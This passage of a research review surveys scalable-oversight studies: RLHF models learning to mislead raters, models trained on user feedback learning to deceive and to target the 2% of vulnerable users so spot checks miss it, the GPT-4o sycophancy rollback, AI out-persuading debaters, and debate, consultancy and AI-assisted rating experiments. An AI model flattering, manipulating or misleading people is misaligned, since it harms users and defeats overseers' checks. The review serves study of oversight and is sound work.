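The reward model had much less information than the raters. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reading experiment's code cut off each story after fewer than 500 of its roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They asked GPT-4o to compare the cut stories with the full ones, and it judged that 86–88% of the questions had become unanswerable. The reward model received no story at all. So the AI could rarely work out the right answer, would have received no extra reward for giving it, and could improve only the persuasiveness of its arguments. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the original training, their models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

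Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the earlier pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the task, but it doesn't fully explain the original result. They did not test the other changes separately.

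Wen and colleagues said they withheld the story deliberately, since people with little time can't check a long text either. However, the paper did not mention the cuts and presented the set-up as ordinary RLHF. The reading experiment is better evidence about a narrower case, in which the AI cannot find the right answer and the reward does not distinguish it from wrong ones. An AI that learns from laypeople's ratings of surgical advice might come close to that case on its hardest questions. On questions the AI could answer, the repaired run suggests that a well-informed grader would mostly have rewarded it for being right.

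Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody has tested whether people would still approve more of the repaired model's wrong answers. They didn't retrain the programming model either. About a third of its problem descriptions were cut off before the end, and a limit on program length may have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to read. The programming result therefore still stands, but its size is somewhat uncertain.

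### Approval from users

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on approval can reward a model for misleading people. They distinguish the feedback of paid raters, which Wen and colleagues were trying to imitate, from that of ordinary users, who rate answers during their own conversations and have no duty to check them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else, so a developer who checked a random sample of conversations would have seen almost nothing wrong.

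On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Because several changes were released together, the assessment doesn't show how much the ratings contributed on their own.

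Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and released the model based on the favourable results. The trial with users relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that the update had used as a reward. A model trained to earn those ratings was likely to score well on them whether or not its answers had improved, so the trial was a poor check on the training.

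In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help when users later find out that advice was bad, but it would help less with errors they never discover, because they stay satisfied. OpenAI recognised the flattery within days because flattery is easy to see in a conversation. A tendency to leave out legal exceptions could have gone unnoticed for much longer. The episode doesn't show how often users accepted wrong answers, because nobody compared their ratings with correct answers.

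### Persuasion on request

If training does push an AI towards persuasiveness, it matters how persuasive the AI could become. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people. The researchers had not trained the models for the task, only instructed them to persuade, mainly by providing information.

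In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI without knowing which, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, averaged eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the average shift in opinion compared with a chat about something unrelated.

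| Persuader | Shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters, after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. It had no statistically significant effect on their persuasiveness. In a fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

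The AI's lead over the debaters seems to come from how much it could write. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. In a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the shift produced by the AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

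These results do not measure how well people judge correctness. A policy proposal has no answer key, so someone who changes their mind about one hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Participants were also not asked to judge the AI's work or paid to find errors, and no second AI argued the other side.

Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to check persuaders' claims and compared the results with participants' impressions. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and people felt they had learned just as much from them. An overseer who judges a long, fact-filled answer by how informative it feels would be relying on the same impression. Knowledge of the subject offered limited protection. The AI's lead over human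 persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

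## Experiments with opposing arguments

The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments had no opponent. Debate adds one because its proponents hope that lies are easier to refute than to defend. Researchers were testing this with people by 2020. Most later experiments with human overseers have used questions about stories the overseers could not read.

### A debate as the overseer sees it

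In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran 413 sessions on questions about stories from the QuALITY reading test. They kept only questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and everyone got right with unlimited time. An invented example of the kind of question they used is whether the captain in a science fiction story turns his ship around because the engine failed or because he lost his nerve.

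The debaters can read the whole story, which averages about 28,000 characters. The overseer sees only the question and the two answers, and first estimates how likely each answer is to be correct. Since the story is fiction, the overseer has little basis for judging, and in 91% of debates this estimate was between 45% and 55%. Each debater then writes an opening statement without seeing the other's. A statement can have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story. The interface highlights the quotations, so the overseer knows they are word for word. An accurate quotation can still mislead, as when one debater quotes an engineer reporting a fault and the other quotes a later line in which the engineer admits he made it up.

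After reading both statements, the overseer can comment or ask questions, enters new probabilities, and either stops or pays a small penalty for another round. The overseer's score is

log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

An overseer who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. After two extra rounds, an overseer who is 90% sure scores −0.25 if right and −3.42 if wrong, so false confidence lowers the score sharply. The penalty for extra rounds also keeps debates short, since without it the debaters could go on quoting until the overseer had read most of the story.

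### Debates between people

The first debate experiments that used QuALITY found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long passage wrote one convincing argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Reading both arguments did not help people who hadn't read the whole passage choose the right answer. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments, and people still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

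Michael and colleagues used stronger debaters and let overseers decide how long each exchange lasted. The 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and overseers, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Overseers learned the right answer after each session, so they could improve with practice. They chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which a single person argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. The researchers estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer key.

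Dishonest consultants fooled the overseer 40% of the time. If half of the consultants were dishonest, overseers must have accepted about 88% of the honest ones' answers, so they tended to believe the consultant, honest or not. Michael and colleagues read the transcripts of the failed consultancies and found that in 52% the overseer never got the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had missed important evidence, and in 38% the overseer had overlooked a clear argument. In a third, the overseer had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, before anyone could object.

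When GPT-4 did the arguing instead of people, overseers were right about as often after debate (78%) as after consultancy (80%). GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers, and overseers were right 87% of the time when it did so, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right answer. It also argued weakly in debates, where 35% of its quoted text repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people.

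Overseers were right about three-quarters of the time, but in all four conditions they were too confident when they were wrong. Their average score was −0.89 in human debates and between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions, where they would have scored better by answering 50% at the start and stopping there.

The 10-point advantage of human debate is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the calculation treats sessions as independent although they all drew on the same 19 people. The researchers added consultancy several months after they began collecting debates, so participants had different amounts of practice in the two. The researchers report further checks that support the result, but a larger experiment was needed.

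### Debates between AI systems

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with AI debaters based on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. The model wrote 16 versions of each speech, and a second copy picked the one it found most persuasive. Newer models have long overtaken GPT-4 Turbo, so the scores reflect the AI debaters of that time. The 21 human overseers made 953 judgements on 47 questions about science fiction stories that they couldn't read. Each session had three rounds and a limit of 900 words, which two debaters shared and a single consultant could use in full.

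Overseers gave the wrong verdict in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. People who saw only the question and the answers were wrong 40% of the time. For each condition, the table shows the share of wrong verdicts that had each cause. One verdict could have several causes.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 74% | – |
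| Overseer believed the consultant without plausible evidence | 14% | – |
| Overseer misread something or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% |
| Honest side chose poor quotations | 13% | 67% |
| Honest side did not properly answer its opponent | – | 26% |
| Quotations could hardly show the right answer | 5% | 26% |

In consultancy, the overseer cannot tell whether a consultant who offers no contrary evidence is hiding some or none exists, just as the layperson who has never heard of the hearsay exception cannot tell that it has been left out. In debate, the opponent has a reason to produce that evidence, and most mistakes happened because the opponent did this badly. More skilled debaters might therefore make debate more accurate, although they would also be better at lying.

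Khan and colleagues ranked AI debaters by how often an AI judge sided with them. The more persuasive the debaters were, the more often the judge reached the right answer. With consultants, which argue without an opponent, the judge was right less often as they became more persuasive. This agrees with Wen and colleagues' finding that an AI trained to win approval without an opponent misleads people more.

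Letting overseers question the debaters between rounds did not improve the overseers' accuracy, but combining several people's verdicts on the same question did. When the researchers weighted the votes by confidence, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Overseers' confidence also indicated how likely they were to be right. If overseers who could not question the debaters had declined to answer whenever they were less than 75% sure, they would have answered 65% of the questions and got 94% of those right.

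Much of the benefit seems to come from the verified quotations. An AI judge was most accurate when it saw only quotations, less accurate with both quotations and arguments, and least accurate with only arguments. Khan and colleagues point out that without a quotation checker, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. An overseer in a real case needs a similar source of verified evidence, such as a court rule that anyone can look up.

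### Overseers who already hold an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether debate also works on people who already have strong views about the topic. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, they recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. They gave a verdict before and after three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant. OpenAI's GPT-4o played every AI role and cited reference sources. The consultant argued for the true verdict about half the time. Each condition had 448 sessions.

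| Participants | Debate: before → after | Consultancy: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Before hearing any arguments, the two groups were almost equally accurate and not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Their general beliefs therefore helped them little in judging these particular claims, and they mostly lacked knowledge. Debate then raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. The sceptics should have gained less if they had been defending their beliefs against the evidence.

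The consultancy results also suggest that participants knew little and leaned towards the AI. When the consultant argued against a participant's first verdict, the participant gave it up in 75% of cases if the consultant was right and 51% if the consultant was wrong. Overall, about 60% of participants who met a disagreeing consultant changed sides, although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often triggered resistance. People with strong confirmation bias would have kept their first verdict more often.

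Mainstream participants ended up agreeing with 71% of the consultants who were wrong, compared with 53% for the sceptics. The mainstream group went from the right verdict to the wrong one in 22.9% of their consultancies and 8.6% of their debates. The difference in accuracy between the groups in consultancy was not statistically significant once Rahman and colleagues allowed for each person having judged several claims (p = 0.11), so it does not establish that sceptics make better overseers, although Beck and colleagues' results on scepticism about AI also suggested this. Debate improved accuracy over consultancy by a significant 15 points in the mainstream group, but the improvement of about 5 points among sceptics was not significant.

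A more recent study with human judges, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), found a larger gain in accuracy, from 41.3% before debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). People who started out less confident gained more. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, but the data provide no evidence for this, since accuracy there rose only from 50.6% to 58.4% (p = 1.0). Weaker AI models did not improve their judgements through debate.

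### Overseers who can see the work but not follow it

An overseer who has no access to a story could understand it if they read it, whereas someone judging expert work can often see all of it but not understand it.

A team at New York University tried to test whether debate helps people who lack the knowledge to judge an answer, using participants who had never programmed. Participants saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which output the program would produce. GPT-4 Turbo, and later Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, argued for one output (consultancy) or both (debate), and participants could search the web. The team dropped the project after two pilots with five people each. On easy questions, the models could not argue convincingly for the wrong output, and on harder ones, they made too many mistakes even when they argued for the right one. Consultants misled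 so few people that debate had little room to improve their judgments. The failure is therefore better evidence about the models of the time than about debate, and a test with people who lack the relevant knowledge is still missing.

Other researchers have used weaker AI models in place of people. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a Google DeepMind study, had Gemini 1.5 Pro debate questions from nine sets, which included reading, mathematics, programming, logic and science. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones. Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets. Its advantage over letting the judge answer alone was much less consistent:

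- When only the debaters could see the source text, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. Every judge did better still by reading the text itself.
- When the judge could see everything, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made both Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate.

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle judges the most informative, because Gemma 7B may have been too weak to use the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself. With those two judges, debate gave a small benefit or none. The researchers suggest that models may be worse at judging debates than at answering questions because developers train them mainly to answer questions. If so, the results may understate how much debate can help people.

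*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used much stronger models to study the conditions under which debate helps. One model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a grid puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the debate condition, a copy of the proposer acted as critic, decided whether to agree with the answer, and gave its reasons. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its own answer unopposed, as in open consultancy. Debate helped in three of five pairings, so the title of the paper version, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), somewhat overstates the results.

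The table gives the change in macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. The last column shows the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it did its own checking.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
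| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The successful pairings differed from the failures in two ways. The critic was clearly better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objection instead of simply accepting it. The debater was the stronger problem-solver in all five pairings, so that advantage alone was not enough.

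One success involved a program that was supposed to build a tree, a branching network of n points, with a given total of subtree sizes. The program rejected totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge ran the sample inputs, saw that they worked and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and gave an input on which the program failed. Although the judge could not have written the program, it then worked out the minimum itself, tried three points with a total of 3, saw that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

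In one failure, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong result for an input of 0. The judge wrote out a table of checks in which it falsely claimed that the code handled 0 separately, and it dismissed the objection with high confidence. A correct objection doesn't help an overseer who doesn't check it, and a person without programming experience might not be able to. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) accounts for this concern in its theory by making its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

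Most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers. Accepting a wrong answer is the mistake that does the most damage when verdicts are used to train an AI. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first message. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw no further rounds reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues had also found that cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

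Later rounds may matter more during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies models that learn from an AI judge's verdicts. When the judge was deliberately weakened, the critic, who argues second, swayed it easily. Letting the first debater reply restored accuracy almost to the level a normal judge had reached without the reply. A reply may therefore be unnecessary when the critic is honest and the judge can check its claims, but valuable when the critic is learning to win.

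Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They also report that one of the gains shrank, but remained significant, when they simplified the judge's instructions. They chose tasks whose answers a computer can check, and they do not know whether the result extends to work without such answers, such as research proposals.

### What debate has to beat

Debate has mostly succeeded against consultancy in which the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues call this a weak baseline. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that beating it shows only that always hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side in half of cases.

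Signal detection theory can roughly estimate how much of debate's advantage comes from hearing both sides. If an overseer hears two consultants separately, one for each answer, and picks the more convincing, they are right with probability Φ(d′/√2), assuming the two impressions are independent. The term d′ measures how well the overseer tells honest consultants from dishonest ones, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. In Michael and colleagues' study, overseers accepted 88% of honest consultants and 40% of dishonest ones. This implies a d′ of 1.43, so hearing both would give 84% accuracy. The table repeats the calculation for the other two human studies. Khan and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so their figure assumes a neutral cut-off, and any other cut-off would make it higher.

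| Study | One consultant | Two separate consultants (calculated) | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 74% | 84% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 60% | 68% | 70% |

On these rough figures, hearing the other side accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and the debaters' replies to each other add two points at most. The calculation slightly understates the value of debate because it ignores reading time. In the first two studies, a consultant could write twice as much per round as each debater, so debate got the same accuracy with half the text that two consultants would have produced.

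*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares debate with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a case for each answer but the two sides never respond to each other. On easy questions, the judge was right 73.5% of the time with one consultant, 82.2% with double consultancy and 82.5% with debate. On hard questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Replies seem to have helped more on the hard questions, but still less than adding a second side did. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also uses double consultancy as a baseline, along with a judge who gets no help.

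In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it believes. This is closer to real use because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out, a person who has to accept or reject one model's answer is already in a consultancy. It is also a harder baseline to beat, because the model is usually right and a judge who simply believes it will do well. Kenton and colleagues compared it with "open debate", in which one debater argues for the answer it would have given anyway and a second argues against it. In open consultancy, the judge was about as likely to believe the AI when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, the judge caught many more wrong answers but also rejected more right ones.

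Whether that trade raises overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. On the questions with a hidden text, the AI chose correctly 88% of the time, so each point lost on right answers cancelled a gain of about seven points on wrong ones. Open consultancy gave higher overall accuracy than open debate on those questions. If the AI were right 95% of the time, each point lost would cancel a gain of 19 points. The models in Elasky and colleagues' study solved only 61–74% of the problems when answering directly, so their critics had far more errors to find. A developer who is training an AI might choose open debate even if it lowers accuracy somewhat, because approving wrong answers teaches the AI to give them.

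No human study described here compares debate with open consultancy. Recchia and colleagues' chat experiment comes closest, and in it, reading arguments for both answers beforehand brought no significant gain. In their second experiment, an opponent might have raised the objection that the freelancers missed in their web research.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that accuracy is the wrong measure in any case. Suppose an overseer believes whatever an AI says, and the AI is right 90% of the time. The overseer is 90% accurate, but the AI would earn exactly the same approval by lying. To capture this, they propose the agent score difference:

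agent score difference = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after hearing an AI argue for it, and p_false is the same probability for the false answer. The two come from separate sessions, so they need not add up to 100%. If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. For the overseer who believes everything, it is log(1) − log(1) = 0. In a debate where identical AIs speak simultaneously, the judge sees the same transcript whichever side a given AI is on, so the measure depends only on how well the judge does.

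Rahman and colleagues' results can illustrate the difference if shares of participants are treated as probabilities. Participants agreed with 84% of the consultants who were right and 63% of those who were wrong, and the natural log of the ratio of these shares is about 0.29. In debate, 70% sided with the right debater and 30% with the wrong one, which gives about 0.85. The advantage of being truthful was therefore much larger in debate, although accuracy was only ten points higher.

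Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues ran their own experiment on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models as the agents. They scored the results with a version of the measure equal to 2 × (p_true − p_false), which ranges from −2 to 2.

| Method | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate | 1.37–1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One unopposed argument | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, with questions from the judge | 0.28–0.37 |

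The judge was much easier to mislead after questioning the consultant than after reading a single argument. The researchers suspect that conversation gives the consultant more chances to manipulate the judge. Human overseers may differ, since many of Recchia and colleagues' successful participants caught GPT-3.5 by questioning it until it contradicted itself. The judge did best with debate, but only slightly better than when it heard nothing.

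A judge who ignores the AI can score well on this measure if the questions are easy enough, so a high score doesn't mean that the judge learned anything from the AI. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore also report how accurate the judge's probabilities were, and debate did better on that too. The measure also relies on current models lying, when told to, as well as a deceptive system would. GPT-4 failed to do this as a consultant in Michael and colleagues' experiment. Because the measure is an average, a method can score well and still let through a rare but very harmful lie, so the measure's designers suggest looking at the worst cases as well.

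## Experiments on what help to give overseers

An AI can give an overseer an opposing argument, its verdict, its reasons, the sources it found or a list of possible mistakes, and a designer can choose when the overseer sees them. A fair test compares how well the overseer and the AI do together with how well the more accurate of the two does alone.

On average, people working with AI do worse than the better of the two would do alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the review that Recchia and colleagues cited, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. To compare tasks with different scoring, it divided each difference in performance by the standard deviation of the scores. People with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.23 below whichever of the two did better alone. That second benchmark is demanding, since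 a manager who wanted to match it by choosing the person or the AI would have to know in advance which would do better.

The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people did better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI did better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. The review describes experiments that used the same interface on different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying birds in photographs scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

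Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when to overrule the AI. Signal detection theory gives a simpler explanation for the hotel result. Someone who scores 55% on a two-way question has a d′ of about 0.25. If that person's errors are independent of the AI's, even combining their judgments perfectly would give only 73.4% accuracy. The participants could add almost nothing to the AI's judgment, so overruling it was nearly always likely to lower their accuracy.

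The kind of task mattered too. When people chose among fixed options, as overseers usually do, a person and an AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. When people produced something open-ended, such as text or an image, the pair did slightly better, though that gain could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

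Most of the AI systems in that review were older than today's language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updated the review for generative AI only and found the same pattern in an almost entirely new set of studies. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments measured the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. People with AI did better when they and the AI handled different parts of the work, but the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

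People can also contribute when they know things the AI doesn't. In an experiment with professional radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) found that an AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did.

### Sending people the answers the AI is unsure of

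If people do worst where the AI is strongest, a designer can avoid showing them those answers. Jain and colleagues tested this on 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini had written for users. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers took the majority label as the ground truth. They also built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations and gives a verdict.

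The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence to measure its confidence, and discarded runs that broke the required format, which left about 33 on average. They took the majority verdict as the AI's answer and the share of runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence. For example, if the AI judged a sentence accurate in 20 of 33 runs, its answer was "accurate" with 61% confidence. The system accepted the AI's answer when its confidence was above 62%, and otherwise used the majority vote of human raters who had worked without AI help. The first row of the table follows from the other two.

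| Sentences | Number | AI alone | Majority vote of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI confidence above 62% | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| AI confidence 62% or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

A single rater scored 75.1% on the full set, and the vote added more than five points. (An appendix gives the vote's score as 84.7%, which would still leave the AI ahead.) Both the AI and the raters did worse on the 280 doubtful sentences, but the AI's accuracy fell by about 32 points and the raters' by only 11. The gain from sending those sentences to people is

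share of answers sent × (people's accuracy on them − the AI's accuracy on them)

which is 14.6% × (71.3% − 60.5%), or 1.6 points. That lifts the whole system from 87.7% to 89.3%.

The method therefore needs an AI whose confidence tracks its accuracy, and people who don't struggle with exactly the same sentences as the AI. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to score the system, which slightly inflates the result. However, a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone.

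Routing selects the answers on which the overseer compares best with the AI, without changing the overseer's knowledge, bias or effort. It could also weaken the overseer's tendency to miss rare mistakes, because mistakes are more common among the routed answers. About one in eight of the AI's verdicts on all the sentences is wrong, compared with four in ten of its verdicts on the 280 routed sentences.

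The combined system sends people only the answers on which the AI is unsure, so no person checks its confident mistakes. These made up about 125 of the system's roughly 205 errors. Running a model many times shows which questions it answers inconsistently, but the model appears confident when it makes the same mistake every time. If training on approval leaves an AI with consistent, plausible errors, routing by confidence would send people few of them.

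### Evidence, reasons and verdicts

Jain and colleagues then tested what to show the raters on the doubtful sentences. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without help, eight saw different parts of the AI's output, and one saw two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts.

For the claim that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C, the search results are the pages the AI found. The evidence is a short list of quotations from those pages, such as a food database's figure of 58.8 mg per 100 g, and a program checks that each quotation matches its source word for word. The reasoning is that adults need 40 mg a day, so the claim holds. The verdict is "accurate", and the confidence might be 95%.

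Showing raters search results with selected evidence, and nothing else, was the only form of help that significantly raised their accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. (One caption gives the unaided score as 69.3%, but 67.3% fits the other results.) The table splits the scores by whether the AI's own verdict was right. The d′ column, calculated from this split, measures how well raters distinguished the AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones, treating agreement with the AI as accepting its verdict.

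| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 0.85 |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 1.18 |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | 0.95 |

Showing raters quoted evidence helped them when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, so they became better at telling correct sentences from incorrect ones. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts made raters agree with it more whether it was right or wrong, so this mostly shifted their cut-off for agreeing. On sentences the AI got wrong, these raters over-relied on it and did significantly worse than people without help. Quotations may avoid this problem because the AI can reach a wrong verdict by misreading good sources, and a rater who sees only the sources can read them correctly.

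Raters were 68.7% accurate when they saw search results without the selected evidence, although they spent longer on each sentence than with any other form of help. The extra reading apparently did little for people who didn't know which passage mattered. Accuracy was lowest, at 64.9%, when raters saw the two opposing outputs. These caused no over-reliance, but they also didn't help when the AI was right, and they were twice as long as the next longest form of help. Jain and colleagues had not trained their model to argue for both sides, so this was a weak version of debate.

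The case against showing verdicts with reasons is stronger than the case for showing evidence. The over-reliance on verdicts with reasons was large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The gain from evidence had a p-value of 0.023, and with nine forms of help tested, at least one p-value that low would occur about one time in five even if none of them worked. The gain was also smaller, and not significant, when the researchers offered a bonus.

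The researchers ran the evidence condition again to collect enough ratings for a majority vote, and they let earlier participants return. Single raters now scored 75.1% on the 280 sentences and the majority vote scored 84.5%, which brought the whole system to 91.3%. Jain and colleagues compare this with the 89.3% from unaided raters, but those raters had worked in the first round, when everyone was new to the task, so part of the two-point gain could come from practice.

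A final round supports that suspicion. Unaided raters from the same pool, who by then had more experience, scored 82.7% on the full set of sentences, compared with 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 doubtful sentences they scored 74.1%, compared with 67.3% for the unaided group in the second round. That rise of nearly seven points is slightly larger than the rise from evidence. The better raters may also have been more likely to come back. With raters this good, the whole system reached 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence, a negligible difference.

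The fullest help, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, now made single raters less accurate on the doubtful sentences, at 70.0%. The AI was right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so help that drew practised raters towards its verdict was likely to make them worse. On sentences where the AI was more confident, some of the fuller forms of help did better than evidence, but the AI alone was more accurate than raters with any kind of help. Jain and colleagues conclude that designers have to keep adapting the help as raters improve. In this experiment, the form of help that worked best in the second round gave almost no benefit in the last.

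### AI-written critiques

Evidence leaves the overseer to find the mistake. A critique points to it, and can also point to a mistake that isn't there.

In an early test at OpenAI, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had people look for flaws in summaries that focused on one aspect of a text. For example, one summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the useful critique was that the story takes place inside the video game Minecraft. Some people worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques written by a language model and could adopt or edit any of them.

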